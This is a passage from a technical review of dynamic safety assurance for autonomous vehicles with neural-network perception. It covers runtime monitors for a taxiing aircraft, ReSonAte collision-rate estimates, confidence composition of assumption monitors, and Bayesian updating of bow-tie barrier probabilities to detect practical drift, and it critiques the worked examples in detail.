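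- The inertial monitor adds up measurements of acceleration, starting from the best estimate of the other two. It is the last resort when neither is available.

The monitors compensate for one another's weaknesses. The GPS and inertial estimates drift unless corrected, because adding up velocities or accelerations also adds up their errors. The vision monitor does not drift this way, but it would fail if the markings were worn or hidden, and TaxiNet might well fail too. A fourth monitor checks whether TaxiNet's inputs resemble its training data, and the software uses the result to decide when the aircraft can resume after slowing or halting.

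A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence at each moment and passes that monitor's estimate to a contingency manager, which commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. The manager bases its command on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives TaxiNet and the monitors time to produce better estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops. Collins generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that the software meets them.

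To simulate defects, Collins tested the design with badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and tested at 16:00, and another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. Cofer's slides show the monitors intervening in individual runs but give no rates of missed violations or false alarms, so they don't allow a direct comparison with Asaadi and colleagues' model.

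The proofs show only that the selector and manager follow their specifications, not that the GPS estimate is accurate beside a particular hangar. Cofer also questions whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because GPS and a runway map give a good idea of where the aircraft is. A monitor for recognising pedestrians would have no comparably simple way to check the network.

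Collins Aerospace wanted machine-checkable assurance cases that covered behaviour at both design time and run time. The argument it built with Resolute for the taxiing aircraft has branches about the diversity of the monitors, the proofs for the selector and manager, and the actions that minimize stops. If an engineer removed a monitor from the architecture model behind the argument, software could detect that the claim about several monitors no longer had support. But this check concerns the design, so the argument would be the same whether the GPS signal was good or bad. For the next problem, collision avoidance, Cofer set the goal of combining "static and dynamic evidence" in one assurance case.

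### An argument that changes colour

Collins exported its argument to AdvoCATE, NASA's tool for writing assurance cases. According to NASA's *AdvoCATE* page, the tool combines hazard analyses, requirements, GSN arguments, bow-tie diagrams and verification results, and can create parts of an argument from reusable patterns. NASA's researchers later added ways of showing live data beside the case. For taxiing, Denney and Pai describe a table of safety indicators, each linked to the claim, assumption, event or barrier it concerns. AdvoCATE uses data from simulations or external sensors to show each indicator in green when it meets its threshold and in red when it does not.

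In 2023, Denney and colleagues went further with a scheme that colours the argument itself. Green means very high or full confidence in the evidence, orange means uncertainty, and red means very low confidence or none. Engineers write the condition on each item of evidence in a small formal language. One condition requires that a signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps. Another, for an underwater vehicle, compares an anomaly detector's score with a threshold of 20 to decide whether a network's inputs are out of distribution.

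A parent claim turns green only if all its sub-claims are green, and orange if some are orange but none are red. The strict rule turns the parent red if any sub-claim is red, while the permissive rule does so only if none of the other sub-claims are green.

Take the simplified case for the taxiing aircraft, in which three sub-claims support the claim that it does not leave the sides of the runway:

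| Estimates accurate | Controller steers well | Stops on unfamiliar images | Parent, strict rule | Parent, permissive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | Green | Green | Green |
| Orange | Green | Green | Orange | Orange |
| Red | Green | Green | Red | No colour defined |
| Red | Orange | Orange | Red | Red |
| Red | Red | Green | Red | No colour defined |

The permissive rule assigns none of the three colours to a parent claim when one of its sub-claims is red and another is green. Denney and colleagues presumably intended orange, but software needs an explicit rule.

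Neither rule suits this argument very well. If the images become unfamiliar, confidence in TaxiNet's estimates turns red and the aircraft stops as designed. The strict rule then turns the top claim red, although the aircraft is safely stopped on the runway. If the controller fails while the other two sub-claims stay green, the permissive rule would presumably turn the parent orange, although an aircraft that cannot steer properly may be about to leave the runway. The problem is how the argument combines its sub-claims. The first and third can partly substitute for each other, since either accurate estimates or a timely stop will keep the aircraft safe, but the second is necessary whenever the aircraft is moving. An argument that represented these relationships separately would give better colours under a simple rule.

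Denney and colleagues illustrated the coloured argument with an aircraft that lands using a camera, and connected their taxiing metrics to simulations. They also mentioned finer scales, such as a spectrum of colours that varies with a probability.

Other work at NASA's Ames Research Center applies the same idea to a fleet of small mapping rovers. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) starts with a bow-tie diagram of what happens when a rover misjudges its position. Two checks protect the position-estimation software from very large sensor errors, and the team initially assumed in the assurance case that each would catch 99 per cent of them. Monitors on the rover check for such errors and send their results to the ground control software, which calculates the measures the case depends on. These include simple counts,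 such as how often a rover has detected a position error, so the team uses "assurance measure" more loosely than Asaadi and colleagues do. Counts are easier to check than a probability from a statistical model, but they reveal a problem only after it has happened.

### Why the argument stays fixed during a run

The assurance case is dynamic in that Asaadi and colleagues' measure updates confidence in one claim as the aircraft moves. Everything else, including TaxiNet, the decision trees, the probability tables and the argument, stayed fixed during a run.

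The researchers prefer to change arguments between missions, at points fixed in advance, because arguments serve mainly to convince people, and nobody can review a new one in the two seconds before an aircraft leaves the runway.

Another reason arguments should not change often, according to Denney and colleagues, is that their purpose is to establish enough confidence for somebody to approve the system. The remaining task in operation is to confirm that the system still meets the standard it met on approval. If the argument kept changing, that standard could change too, and it would be hard to say what anyone had approved.

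Denney and Pai give a third reason when they criticize other dynamic schemes, which let a system trade some safety for performance when conditions seem good. They think such trades can start practical drift towards looser safeguards. They prefer a case that always covers the worst credible effects, with measurements to show whether operation is moving away from the case.

These are good reasons not to let software rewrite an argument during a taxi run. They also mean that much depends on what people do afterwards, and in 2023 Denney and colleagues still listed a process for changing the case among their next steps. Denney and Pai have since worked out how to revise risk estimates from the records of many missions. They expect software to make some of the resulting changes to the case and assign the rest to people.

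## Risk and confidence computed from monitors in a simulated car and an underwater vehicle

The taxiing aircraft's software computes a probability for one claim, that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. Safety usually depends on several things, such as a network that detects obstacles, a working radar and brakes that respond in time. Two university teams in DARPA's programme combined several monitors' readings into one figure for how safe the system is at that moment. The Vanderbilt team listed what could go wrong and estimated how often it would end in an accident. The University of Pennsylvania team started from a mathematical proof that the system is safe, then estimated the probability that the proof still applied.

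### A bow-tie diagram whose numbers change with conditions

In an ordinary bow-tie diagram, each barrier has a fixed probability of working. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) makes that probability a function of the current state, which includes the faults present, the environment (such as rain) and the monitors' outputs. The rate of each threat can also depend on the state.

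The main example is a car driving through a town in the CARLA driving simulator. A neural network steers a path using images from three cameras. A separate emergency braking system takes over if radar detects an object closer than the car's stopping distance. The diagram covers one hazard, an obstruction in the road. The threats are a pedestrian crossing (T1) and a vehicle in the car's path (T2), and the network is the barrier against both (B1 and B2). If the network fails, the car approaches the obstruction too fast, which is the diagram's central event. Emergency braking (B3) is then the only barrier left to prevent a collision.

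The collision rate follows from two equations:

R(too fast | s) = R(T1 | s) × [1 − P(B1 | s)] + R(T2 | s) × [1 − P(B2 | s)]

R(collision | s) = R(too fast | s) × [1 − P(B3 | s)]

Here R is a rate per minute, P is the probability that a barrier works, and s is the current state. The chance of at least one collision in t minutes is 1 − e^(−Rt), where R is the collision rate. If the state is uncertain, the software averages over the possible states, weighting each by its probability.

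The team used simulations to estimate the barriers' probabilities. For B2 they ran 300 scenarios with a vehicle in the way and no pedestrians, and counted how often the car still approached too fast. If the barrier failed in k out of n scenes with a given condition, they estimated its probability of working as 1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2). This formula, Laplace's rule of succession, stops a small sample from producing a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

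The network turned out to be a weak barrier. It worked about 42 per cent of the time when the centre camera was clear and 35 per cent when it was blurred, and the team used the same figures for pedestrians. Emergency braking depended on rain, which made the simulated radar noisier:

| Rain, as a share of the simulator's maximum | Probability that emergency braking works |
|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 0.833 |
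| 20–40% | 0.700 |
| 40–60% | 0.714 |
| 60–80% | 0.042 |
| Over 80% | 0.056 |
| Any amount, with a failed radar | 0 |

The apparent improvement in braking in the heaviest rain may only reflect the number of scenes. Laplace's rule gives an estimated success probability of 0.042 if braking failed in all 22 scenes and 0.056 if it failed in all 16.

Suppose one pedestrian and one vehicle get in the way every minute, rates chosen here only to show how the equations behave. The barrier probabilities are the team's, with the centre camera as the only influence on the network.

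| Conditions | Too-fast approaches per minute | Collisions per minute | Chance of a collision within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear camera, little rain | 1.17 | 0.19 | 18% |
| Blurred camera, little rain | 1.30 | 0.22 | 19% |
| Clear camera, 60–80% rain | 1.17 | 1.12 | 67% |
| Clear camera, failed radar | 1.17 | 1.17 | 69% |

Heavy rain multiplies the collision rate by nearly six, while a blurred centre camera raises it by about 11 per cent. An engineer trying to make this car safer would see from the diagram that the radar needs fixing first.

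The full model uses seven variables for the network barrier. Six are yes-or-no outputs from detectors that check the three cameras for blur and blockage. The seventh is a score from an assurance monitor, a second neural network trained to reproduce ordinary camera images. This second network reproduces unfamiliar images badly, so a large error suggests that an image is out of distribution.

Testing every combination of seven variables would take a great many simulations. The team instead measured the effect of each variable separately and combined the results on the assumption that the variables are independent. For two conditions this gives:

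P(B | s₁, s₂) = P(B | s₁) × P(B | s₂) / P(B)

If the network barrier works 40 per cent of the time overall, blur on both the centre and right cameras reduces this to 0.351 × 0.270 / 0.40, or about 24 per cent. The shortcut can give badly wrong results when the assumption is false. For example, two conditions that each raise a barrier's success from 50 to 80 per cent would together give a probability of 128 per cent.

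### How well the estimates matched the collisions

Hartsell and colleagues tested the estimates in 608 simulated runs. They varied the cloud, rain and standing water, and added bright images, blur and blocked cameras. The car averaged 0.829 collisions a minute.

They predicted the number of collisions in each run with both the changing estimate and the fixed rate of 0.829, which nobody could have known in advance. The changing estimate still did better, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7. (Log-likelihood measures how probable a model makes the observed results, and higher is better.) Over 608 runs, this is strong evidence that the conditions help predict risk. The gain per run was modest. On average, the changing estimate made each result about 5 per cent more probable.

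The estimated collision rates were too high in bad conditions. In the worst of six scenes that the team ran 20 times each, the estimate was 1.96 collisions a minute and the actual rate was 1.67. Hartsell and colleagues note that estimates above 1 tend to be too high. At the low end, the estimates were too low. On the line they fitted to estimates up to 1, an estimate of 0.4 corresponds to about 0.5 actual collisions a minute. Underestimates matter more for safety, because someone might let the car keep driving on the basis of a low estimate.

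The simulated car crashed almost once a minute, which made its failures easy to study. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that a car fit for public roads would crash so rarely that random simulations might never show a barrier failing. In *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested two methods that search for dangerous scenes by using the results of earlier simulations to choose the next scene. Of the scenes these methods chose, 83 and 92 per cent were high-risk, compared with 66 per cent for random sampling.

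However, scenes counted as "high-risk" partly because ReSonAte estimated a high collision rate for them. The other part of the score counted running stop signs, running red lights and leaving the route, but not collisions. The search is therefore good at finding more scenes like those ReSonAte already rates as dangerous, but may miss scenes whose risk ReSonAte underestimates.

The risk calculation takes about 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs are much slower. The driving network alone took 24 milliseconds per cycle, and adding the monitors raised this to 217 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 3 metres. That is an increase of roughly 800 per cent, compared with DARPA's illustrative first-phase target of 50 per cent for monitoring overhead. Most of the extra load came from the assurance monitor, so a lighter one would reduce the overhead considerably.

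The Vanderbilt team also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. In one run, a thruster lost efficiency at 45 seconds, and the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. After the vehicle redistributed the work among its other thrusters, the estimate fell to 0.15. These changes make sense, but Hartsell and colleagues had not yet checked the estimates against collisions over many runs.

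### From a collision rate to a claim in the case

Vanderbilt University's *Dynamic Assurance* page describes the aim as checking during operation whether design-time guarantees are still valid. ReSonAte's dynamic assurance case evaluator does this for claims about residual risk, the risk that remains with all safeguards in place. Safety cases commonly argue that this risk is as low as reasonably practicable, using an estimate that engineers made before deployment. The evaluator replaces that estimate with a current one. If the new estimate exceeds a preset threshold, the evaluator marks the claim invalid, and the system can then carry out a contingency plan, such as stopping the car or surfacing the underwater vehicle.

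*Safety Assurance Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems* (Hartsell, 2021) also describes using the risk estimate to re-evaluate assurance arguments periodically as conditions change. As in NASA's coloured arguments, the claim's status changes while the argument stays the same.

The experiments in the 2021 paper test the collision estimate but not the evaluator. Hartsell and colleagues class a collision as catastrophic, and no reasonable limit for a catastrophic event would allow one every few minutes, so the claim would have failed as soon as the car set off, even in good weather. A useful test of the evaluator would need a car that normally stays within its limit but sometimes exceeds it.

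### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

The Pennsylvania method suits systems that engineers have already proved safe by closed-loop verification, which calculates every state that a vehicle and its neural-network controller could reach and checks that none is unsafe. The proof holds only under assumptions about where the vehicle starts, how it moves and how accurate its sensors are. If one of these assumptions fails, repeating the calculation on board would usually take too long.

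In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) propose giving each assumption of a proof its own monitor, which uses recent observations to estimate the probability that the assumption holds. A formula combines these probabilities into one confidence that the proof applies. When that confidence falls, the vehicle can switch to a backup controller or ask for help.

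The combined figure is only as good as the monitors' calibration, which Ruchkin and colleagues measure in three ways. In these definitions M is the monitor's output and A is the event that the assumption holds:

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency: E[ |P(A | M) − M| ].
- **Maximum calibration error (MCE)** is the largest gap at any level of confidence: max over p of |P(A | M = p) − p|.
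- **Conservative calibration error (CCE)** is the largest overstatement: max over p of [p − P(A | M = p)].

Suppose a monitor reports a confidence of 0.9 on 100 occasions and 0.3 on another 100. The assumption it monitors holds on 80 of the first 100 and 50 of the second. The monitor therefore overstates its confidence by 0.1 in the first group and understates it by 0.2 in the second. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is the average error, 0.15, and its maximum calibration error (MCE) is 0.2. Its conservative calibration error (CCE) is the largest overstatement, 0.1. Ruchkin and colleagues introduced CCE because missed alarms are unsafe, unlike false alarms. A monitor with a CCE of zero or less never overstates its confidence.

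Platt scaling corrects each monitor by fitting an S-shaped curve from its raw outputs to the observed frequencies. A weight in the fitting can penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. Each monitor can use its own calibration data, so separate teams could develop the monitors.

### Combining confidences of 0.9 and 0.8

Suppose a proof needs two assumptions, and well-calibrated monitors give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that both hold is the product, 0.72. A weighted average with equal weights gives 0.85.

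Averaging the two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.8, gives 0.85, which is too high. The proof needs both assumptions to hold, and they can't both hold more often than the less likely one does, so the true probability is at most 0.8. It is at least 0.7, because the assumptions fail 10 and 20 per cent of the time, so one or the other fails at most 30 per cent of the time. Averaging makes sense for two estimates of the same thing, but these monitors estimate different things. If the second probability fell to zero, the average would still be 0.45, although the probability that both assumptions hold would be zero.

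Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on the error of each method. If the two monitors have maximum calibration errors of at most e₁ and e₂, then:

ECE of the product ≤ max[4e₁e₂, √(Var M₁ × Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂]

ECE of the weighted average ≤ max[e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂, max(w₁, w₂) + e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂]

Var is the variance of a monitor's output, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Both limits require that, once the combined confidence is known, learning whether one assumption holds gives no information about the other. They also require that the combined confidence gives no information about an assumption beyond what its own monitor gives. The limit for the product also requires that knowing the combined confidence does not increase either monitor's variance. Ruchkin and colleagues say this last condition is difficult to prove but always held in their experiments.

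One of the weights must be at least 0.5, so the limit for the average is also at least 0.5. The limit for the product can be small, but only with very good monitors. The maximum errors measured in the first case study below were 0.157 and 0.322, which put the product's limit above 0.53, although its measured ECE was only 0.087. In practice, the evidence that the product is well calibrated therefore comes from the measurements, and the theorem is mainly useful as a reason to multiply rather than average.

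The product can also overstate confidence when the monitors are perfect. If the product is 0.72, each monitor must have reported at least 0.72, so the theorem guarantees only a probability of 0.72 × 0.72, or about 0.52, that both assumptions hold. The gap between the product and the guaranteed probability is at most 0.25. For a more cautious estimate, Ruchkin and colleagues suggest squaring the product, which gives the same 0.52.

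A vehicle may stay safe after violating an assumption, so confidence in the assumptions differs from confidence in safety. The limit on ECE therefore grows by the chance that a run the model cannot explain is safe, plus the chance that a run the model does explain is safe despite violating the assumptions. The same limit on CCE applies to safety because the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold, so the system is safe at least as often as they hold.

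### A car on a hill and a vehicle above a pipeline

The first case study was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car counted as safe if it reached the top within 110 steps. One assumption concerned its starting position and sensor errors. The other was that the car moved as the equations predict on the gentler of two hills. The simulation chose between the hills at random. The team collected 2,002 runs.

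The second system was an underwater vehicle from a DARPA challenge problem, run in a detailed simulator. It had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. One assumption was about its distance and heading, and the other was about its movement and sensors. In a third of the 194 runs, a fin could stick and limit how fast the vehicle turned.

The results below compare the outputs with whether the vehicle stayed safe. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen safe moment gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

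| Method | Car: ECE | Car: CCE | Car: AUC | Underwater: ECE | Underwater: CCE | Underwater: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.316 | 0.796 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.317 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.184 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.742 | 0.188 | 0.417 | 0.807 |
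| Squared product | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.784 | 0.239 | −0.044 | 0.821 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.143 | 0.829 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.328 | 0.572 | 0.760 | 0.140 | 0.220 | 0.917 |

The last two methods learn to combine the monitors from data recorded while both were running. Every combination separated safe from unsafe moments better than either monitor alone. Calibration improved less consistently. For the car, the product's calibration error was roughly half that of the better monitor, but for the underwater vehicle it was barely lower than the first monitor's.

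The product's CCE of about 0.18 means that at some confidence level it overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points. Penalising overconfidence more heavily removed this problem for the underwater vehicle, where the CCE fell to −0.08, but the ECE nearly tripled to 0.31. The heavier penalty made almost no difference for the car, because the second monitor became more cautious on average but less cautious when its confidence was 90 per cent or more. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using confidence as an early warning and not to make the final decision about safety, which seems right given these numbers.

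### What each method needs

| | ReSonAte | Confidence composition |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A list of hazards, threats and barriers | A proof of safety with stated assumptions |
| Result | Collisions per minute | Probability that the proof applies |
| Data | Simulations of each barrier under each condition | Calibration data for each monitor; joint data for the learned methods |
| Independence | Between barriers, and between conditions | Between assumptions, given the combined confidence |

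Neither method avoids the problem of dependence. Ruchkin and colleagues compare ReSonAte to their own Bayesian method, which needs either joint data or strong independence assumptions. Their product needs no joint data only because it also assumes independence.

A false assumption of independence does more harm in ReSonAte than in the product of confidences, because ReSonAte multiplies probabilities of failure. Two barriers that each fail 10 per cent of the time will both fail 1 per cent of the time if they are independent, but up to 10 per cent of the time if the same thing disables both, so the estimate could be ten times too low. The product of confidences multiplies the probabilities that assumptions hold. If one cause makes both assumptions in the earlier example fail together, both hold 80 per cent of the time, and the product of 72 per cent is too cautious. Ruchkin and colleagues say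 that assuming independence is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation, but in this example it is conservative even though they do. A shared sensor fault that made both monitors overconfident at once would be more dangerous.

The bigger obstacle for confidence composition is the proof it requires. The mountain car has only a position and a velocity, and the underwater vehicle's controller uses two measurements. A proof for the CARLA car would need a mathematical model of what three cameras show on a rainy street. Ruchkin and colleagues note that a model that explains more of the real system's behaviour is harder to verify. They also proved their limits on combined error for only two assumptions, and a road vehicle would need many more. ReSonAte can handle the cameras because it needs only the network's failure rate under given conditions.

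Both papers report results from simulation only, and neither reports that a certifier examined the method.

### A hazard that nobody listed

If the CARLA car drove onto black ice, ReSonAte would give the same risk estimate as on a dry road, even though the car could no longer stop in time. The diagram includes rain but not ice, and the cameras would be clear and the radar working. The assurance monitor might help if the ice made the images look unusual, but it would then lower confidence in the network, when the problem was braking.

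A monitor of the Pennsylvania kind could detect the ice even if no one had anticipated it. The proof would assume some relationship between braking and slowing down, and the car would violate that assumption as soon as it slid. The underwater vehicle's second monitor works this way. It compares the last four observations with the equations of motion, so it needs no description of a stuck fin. But such a monitor can detect a problem only after the vehicle has started to move abnormally, and on ice this might leave no time to react.

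Ruchkin and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method needs no complete list of hazards. They say that with relevant models and good monitors, the combined monitor should detect any potential violation of safety. The method can catch unforeseen causes of a failure, but only if the proof's definition of safety covers that failure. The underwater vehicle's proof concerns its distance from the pipeline, so if another vessel crossed its path, both assumptions could hold and confidence could stay high until the two collided.

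The experiments didn't test unforeseen causes either. The team calibrated the monitors on a random half of the data and tested them on the other half, so stuck fins appeared in both. A harder test would leave one type of fault out of the calibration data.

### Adding a check for unfamiliar images

Another way to prepare for the unexpected is to include failure of the neural network in the risk model. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) does this for a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a human-driven one at a set distance. A neural network in each vehicle reads speed-limit signs. A method called SafeML compares the colours in each image with those in training images of the sign the network chose, and flags the image if the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

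A Bayesian network takes the flag, the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors, and computes a probability for each of six states. These range from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure", in which the vehicle falls back on a simpler form of cruise control.

Without the flag, the model depended entirely on the sign reader. If the vehicle was under the limit the network had read, "fully safe" was the most likely state at 0.42, even when the network had misread the sign. Raising the flag cut the probability of "fully safe" to 0.02 and increased that of "critical ML failure" from 0.04 to 0.54, although speed and distance looked normal.

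SafeML flagged eight of the ten images that Arshadizadeh and colleagues list. The network had read two of those eight correctly, so those two flags were false alarms. The paper's table lists the two unflagged images as correctly read, but its text describes them as misread. If the text is right, SafeML missed two errors, and for one of them the model gave "fully safe" as the most likely state. The researchers call the false alarms non-disruptive, but a platoon that often fell back would lose much of the benefit of driving in formation, and ten selected images can't show how often that would happen.

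The method also discards information that ReSonAte keeps. SafeML calculates how far an image is from the training data, but the Bayesian network receives only a yes or no. A slightly unusual image and a completely dark one therefore produce the same 0.54 if the other inputs match. ReSonAte uses a smooth curve, so its estimate can rise gradually as images become less familiar. Its estimates could also be compared with the collisions in its 608 runs. Arshadizadeh and colleagues report only the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether 0.54 is close to the true probability of a failure.

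## Revising the risk estimate from operating records

ReSonAte and the Pennsylvania monitors estimate risk from moment to moment. In Denney and Pai's 2024 proposal, engineers instead revise the estimate between missions. They collect records of many taxi runs, possibly from a whole fleet, and use them to update the probabilities in the safety case's bow-tie diagram. They do this to check whether the aircraft is still as safe as it was at approval.

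### How risk rises while nothing goes wrong

A system may not be operating as its designers assumed, even if it has never had an accident, because of practical drift. The *Safety Management Manual* of ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, attributes this theory to Scott Snook. Designers assume that the technology will work as planned, that staff are trained and motivated, and that people will follow the procedures. In daily operation, some procedures prove impossible to follow, resources run short, and people find workarounds that keep the system running but may bypass its safeguards. Snook argues that this happens in every system, however carefully designed.

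Practical drift can happen without negligence. Denney and Pai compare it to driving at the speed of the surrounding traffic when everyone is over the limit, which is not always unsafe but is riskier in general. The benefit of loosening a safeguard is much easier to see than the added risk. Suppose the chance of running off the runway during a taxi run rises from one in a million to ten in a million. A fleet that makes 10,000 taxi runs a year would probably still go five years without an overrun, and its managers could reasonably feel that the change had worked. The FAA's *ATO SMS Manual* (2022), written for its air traffic organisation, warns against this inference because an event that has never happened can still have a likelihood above zero.

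The remedy is to measure the safeguards themselves, which fail far more often than aircraft leave the runway.

### Attaching counts to events and barriers

Denney and Pai start with measures, which people or sensors can observe directly, such as how far the aircraft had strayed when the software disengaged the neural network. A metric is a number calculated from measures, such as the number of failed disengagements. Adding a threshold and an amount of exposure turns a metric into an indicator, for example no more than two failed disengagements in ten taxi runs. The safety measurement basis consists of all the measures, metrics and indicators, and their links to the events, barriers and claims in the safety case.

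An example from the 2023 talk by Denney and colleagues shows why it helps to measure at several points in a chain of events. For an aircraft that lands itself, the metrics include short landings per 10,000 landings, badly executed flares (the nose-up manoeuvre just before touchdown), and failures in estimating the aircraft's position per ten seconds of descent. An airline might go years without a short landing, but every descent provides data on position estimates.

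The thresholds come from a target level of safety, the highest acceptable probability of the accident. For taxiing, Denney and Pai use an illustrative target of one runway overrun per million taxi operations. Their bow-tie diagram covers one scenario, taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in low visibility and without a crosswind. If a tenth of all taxi operations take place in these conditions, Denney and Pai would allow one overrun per 100,000 such operations.

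That allowance is too high because it lets one scenario have as many overruns as the whole fleet is allowed. If ten scenarios each covered a tenth of operations and had the same allowance, the fleet could have ten overruns in a million operations and still meet every scenario's threshold.

### From ten taxi runs to a new probability

The worked example follows a barrier called perception failover, which should disengage the neural network once the aircraft has strayed by more than a set distance or for more than a set time. The barrier worked in 24 of 32 tests before deployment. All the figures are invented for illustration.

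The obvious estimate of the barrier's reliability is 24/32, or 0.75. But 2,400 successes in 3,200 tests would also give 0.75, and would deserve much more trust. A beta distribution keeps track of the difference. It spreads belief over every possible value of p, the probability that the barrier works, in proportion to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

where a is the number of successes and b the number of failures. The mean is a/(a + b), and the variance is ab/[(a + b)²(a + b + 1)]. With 24 successes and 8 failures the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.075. With a hundred times as many tests, the standard deviation would be a tenth as large.

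The beta distribution is also easy to update. If the runs are independent and p is the same in each, applying Bayes' theorem means adding the new successes to a and the new failures to b.

In the example, the operator lets aircraft stray further before disengaging the network. Denney and Pai insist that the operator must go on counting failures by the original requirement. If the definition of failure loosened along with the barrier, the drift would vanish from the records. By the original definition, the barrier fails in four of the next ten runs:

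Beta(24, 8) → Beta(24 + 6, 8 + 4) = Beta(30, 12)

The new mean is 30/42, or 0.714.

Four failures also breach the indicator's threshold of two in ten. Denney and Pai set that threshold by adding one standard deviation to the mean, which gives 0.825, or roughly eight successes in ten. This makes the indicator very sensitive. If a barrier still worked exactly 75 per cent of the time, 47 per cent of such batches would have three or more failures and lead to a needless investigation.

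Denney and colleagues used a simpler rule in 2023. They calculated how many failures to expect in the next batch and recalculated the overall proportion only if the count exceeded that number. The rule gives the same 0.714 in this example. However, it would not have lowered the estimated risk after a batch with fewer failures than expected, whereas updating a beta distribution can lower the estimate as well as raise it.

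### What the new probability does to the risk

Perception failover protects against centreline markings that are hidden or worn. Denney and Pai assume earlier data equivalent to 10 occurrences of such markings in 200 runs, or 0.05. They reason that the markings must have been obscured in the four runs where the barrier failed, so they update this estimate to 14/210, or 0.067. Putting both new figures into the bow-tie diagram raises the probability of an overrun from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000.

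Denney and Pai summarise the change with a risk ratio, the current probability divided by the approved one, which here is 2.39/1.60, or 1.49. The risk category, which combines bands of probability and severity, stays at "low". They take the unchanged category as a sign that the looser barrier may be acceptable, and the ratio as a sign that risk is rising. Both can be true, but they set no limit for the ratio to help the operator decide what to do. They suggest plotting the ratio over time and fitting a line, whose slope would show how fast the system is drifting.

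Next, the operator permits a larger offset from the centreline, so emergency braking starts later. Denney and Pai suppose that braking now works about 96 per cent of the time, and omit the calculation. The probability of an overrun rises to about 24 in 100,000, and the risk category rises to "medium".

| Stage | Chance of an overrun per run | Ratio to the approved risk | Ratio to one in 100,000 | Category in the paper |
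|---|---|---|---|---|
| As approved | 1.60 in 100,000 | 1 | 1.6 | Low |
| Failover relaxed | 2.39 in 100,000 | 1.49 | 2.4 | Low |
| Braking relaxed too | 24 in 100,000 | 15 | 24 | Medium |

The risk rose so much because braking is the last barrier, and the risk is proportional to how often it fails. A tenfold rise implies that the braking failure rate went from about 0.4 per cent to 4 per cent. Perception failover also became less reliable by about 3.6 percentage points, but this had a far smaller effect on the risk. A slight decline in a very reliable barrier can therefore raise the risk more than an obvious decline in a weak one.

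Emergency braking, the reliable barrier, is also harder to measure. On these figures, the aircraft exceeds its permitted offset and needs to brake about six times in 1,000 runs, so a batch of ten runs would usually contain no information about braking.

### The approved risk was already above the target

Denney and Pai give the final risk ratio as about 10, but that figure compares the new estimate with the previous one. They define the ratio relative to the approved risk, which makes it 15.

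A bigger problem is the assumption that the starting point, the approved risk, meets the target. At 1.60 in 100,000, it is 16 times the fleet-wide target of one in a million, and it exceeds even the generous allowance for this scenario. If a tenth of taxi operations took place in these conditions, they alone would produce 1.6 overruns per million operations across the fleet.

The slip does not affect the method for updating the numbers, which are only illustrations, but it does reveal a limit of the risk ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the aircraft is as safe as when it was approved, so if the approved risk was too high, an aircraft with a ratio of 1 is still too dangerous. Denney and Pai also offer a more general ratio that uses the scenario's target instead of the approved risk. That ratio would have started at 1.6, showing from the first day that the risk was above the target.

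The 2023 talk gave a rule for acting on these results. If the estimated risk rises but stays below the target, Denney and colleagues would improve the barriers or accept the risk. If it rises above the target, they would stop operations and reassess the design. If the final risk rises but stays below the target even though every event and barrier performs as expected, they conclude that the design is incomplete. This partly addresses hazards that nobody listed, though it seems to depend on observing the accidents themselves.

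The probability categories are even less sensitive than the example suggests. Denney and Pai refer readers to the FAA manual for the category definitions, but the manual's bands do not match the example. Its "probable" band runs from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, which covers all three estimates in the table, so a fifteenfold increase would not have changed the category. Bands this wide help in deciding which hazards deserve attention, but an operator who watched only the category could miss a lot of drift.

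### Runs in which the barrier had nothing to do

The most serious flaw is in how Denney and Pai count the six successes. They define p as the probability that the barrier works when it is needed, but they count every taxi run without a failure as a success. This includes any run on which the markings were perfectly clear and the barrier did nothing.

The example contradicts itself on this point. To update the probability of obscured markings, it treats them as having occurred in only four of the ten runs. In that case the barrier had four calls and failed all four. Alternatively, the markings were obscured in all ten runs and the barrier worked in six, but then the update for the markings should have used ten occurrences. Either consistent reading gives a higher risk than the paper's:

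| Reading of the ten runs | Markings obscured | Barrier fails when called | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the runs | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.0125 |
| The paper's update | 0.067 | 0.286 | 0.0190 |
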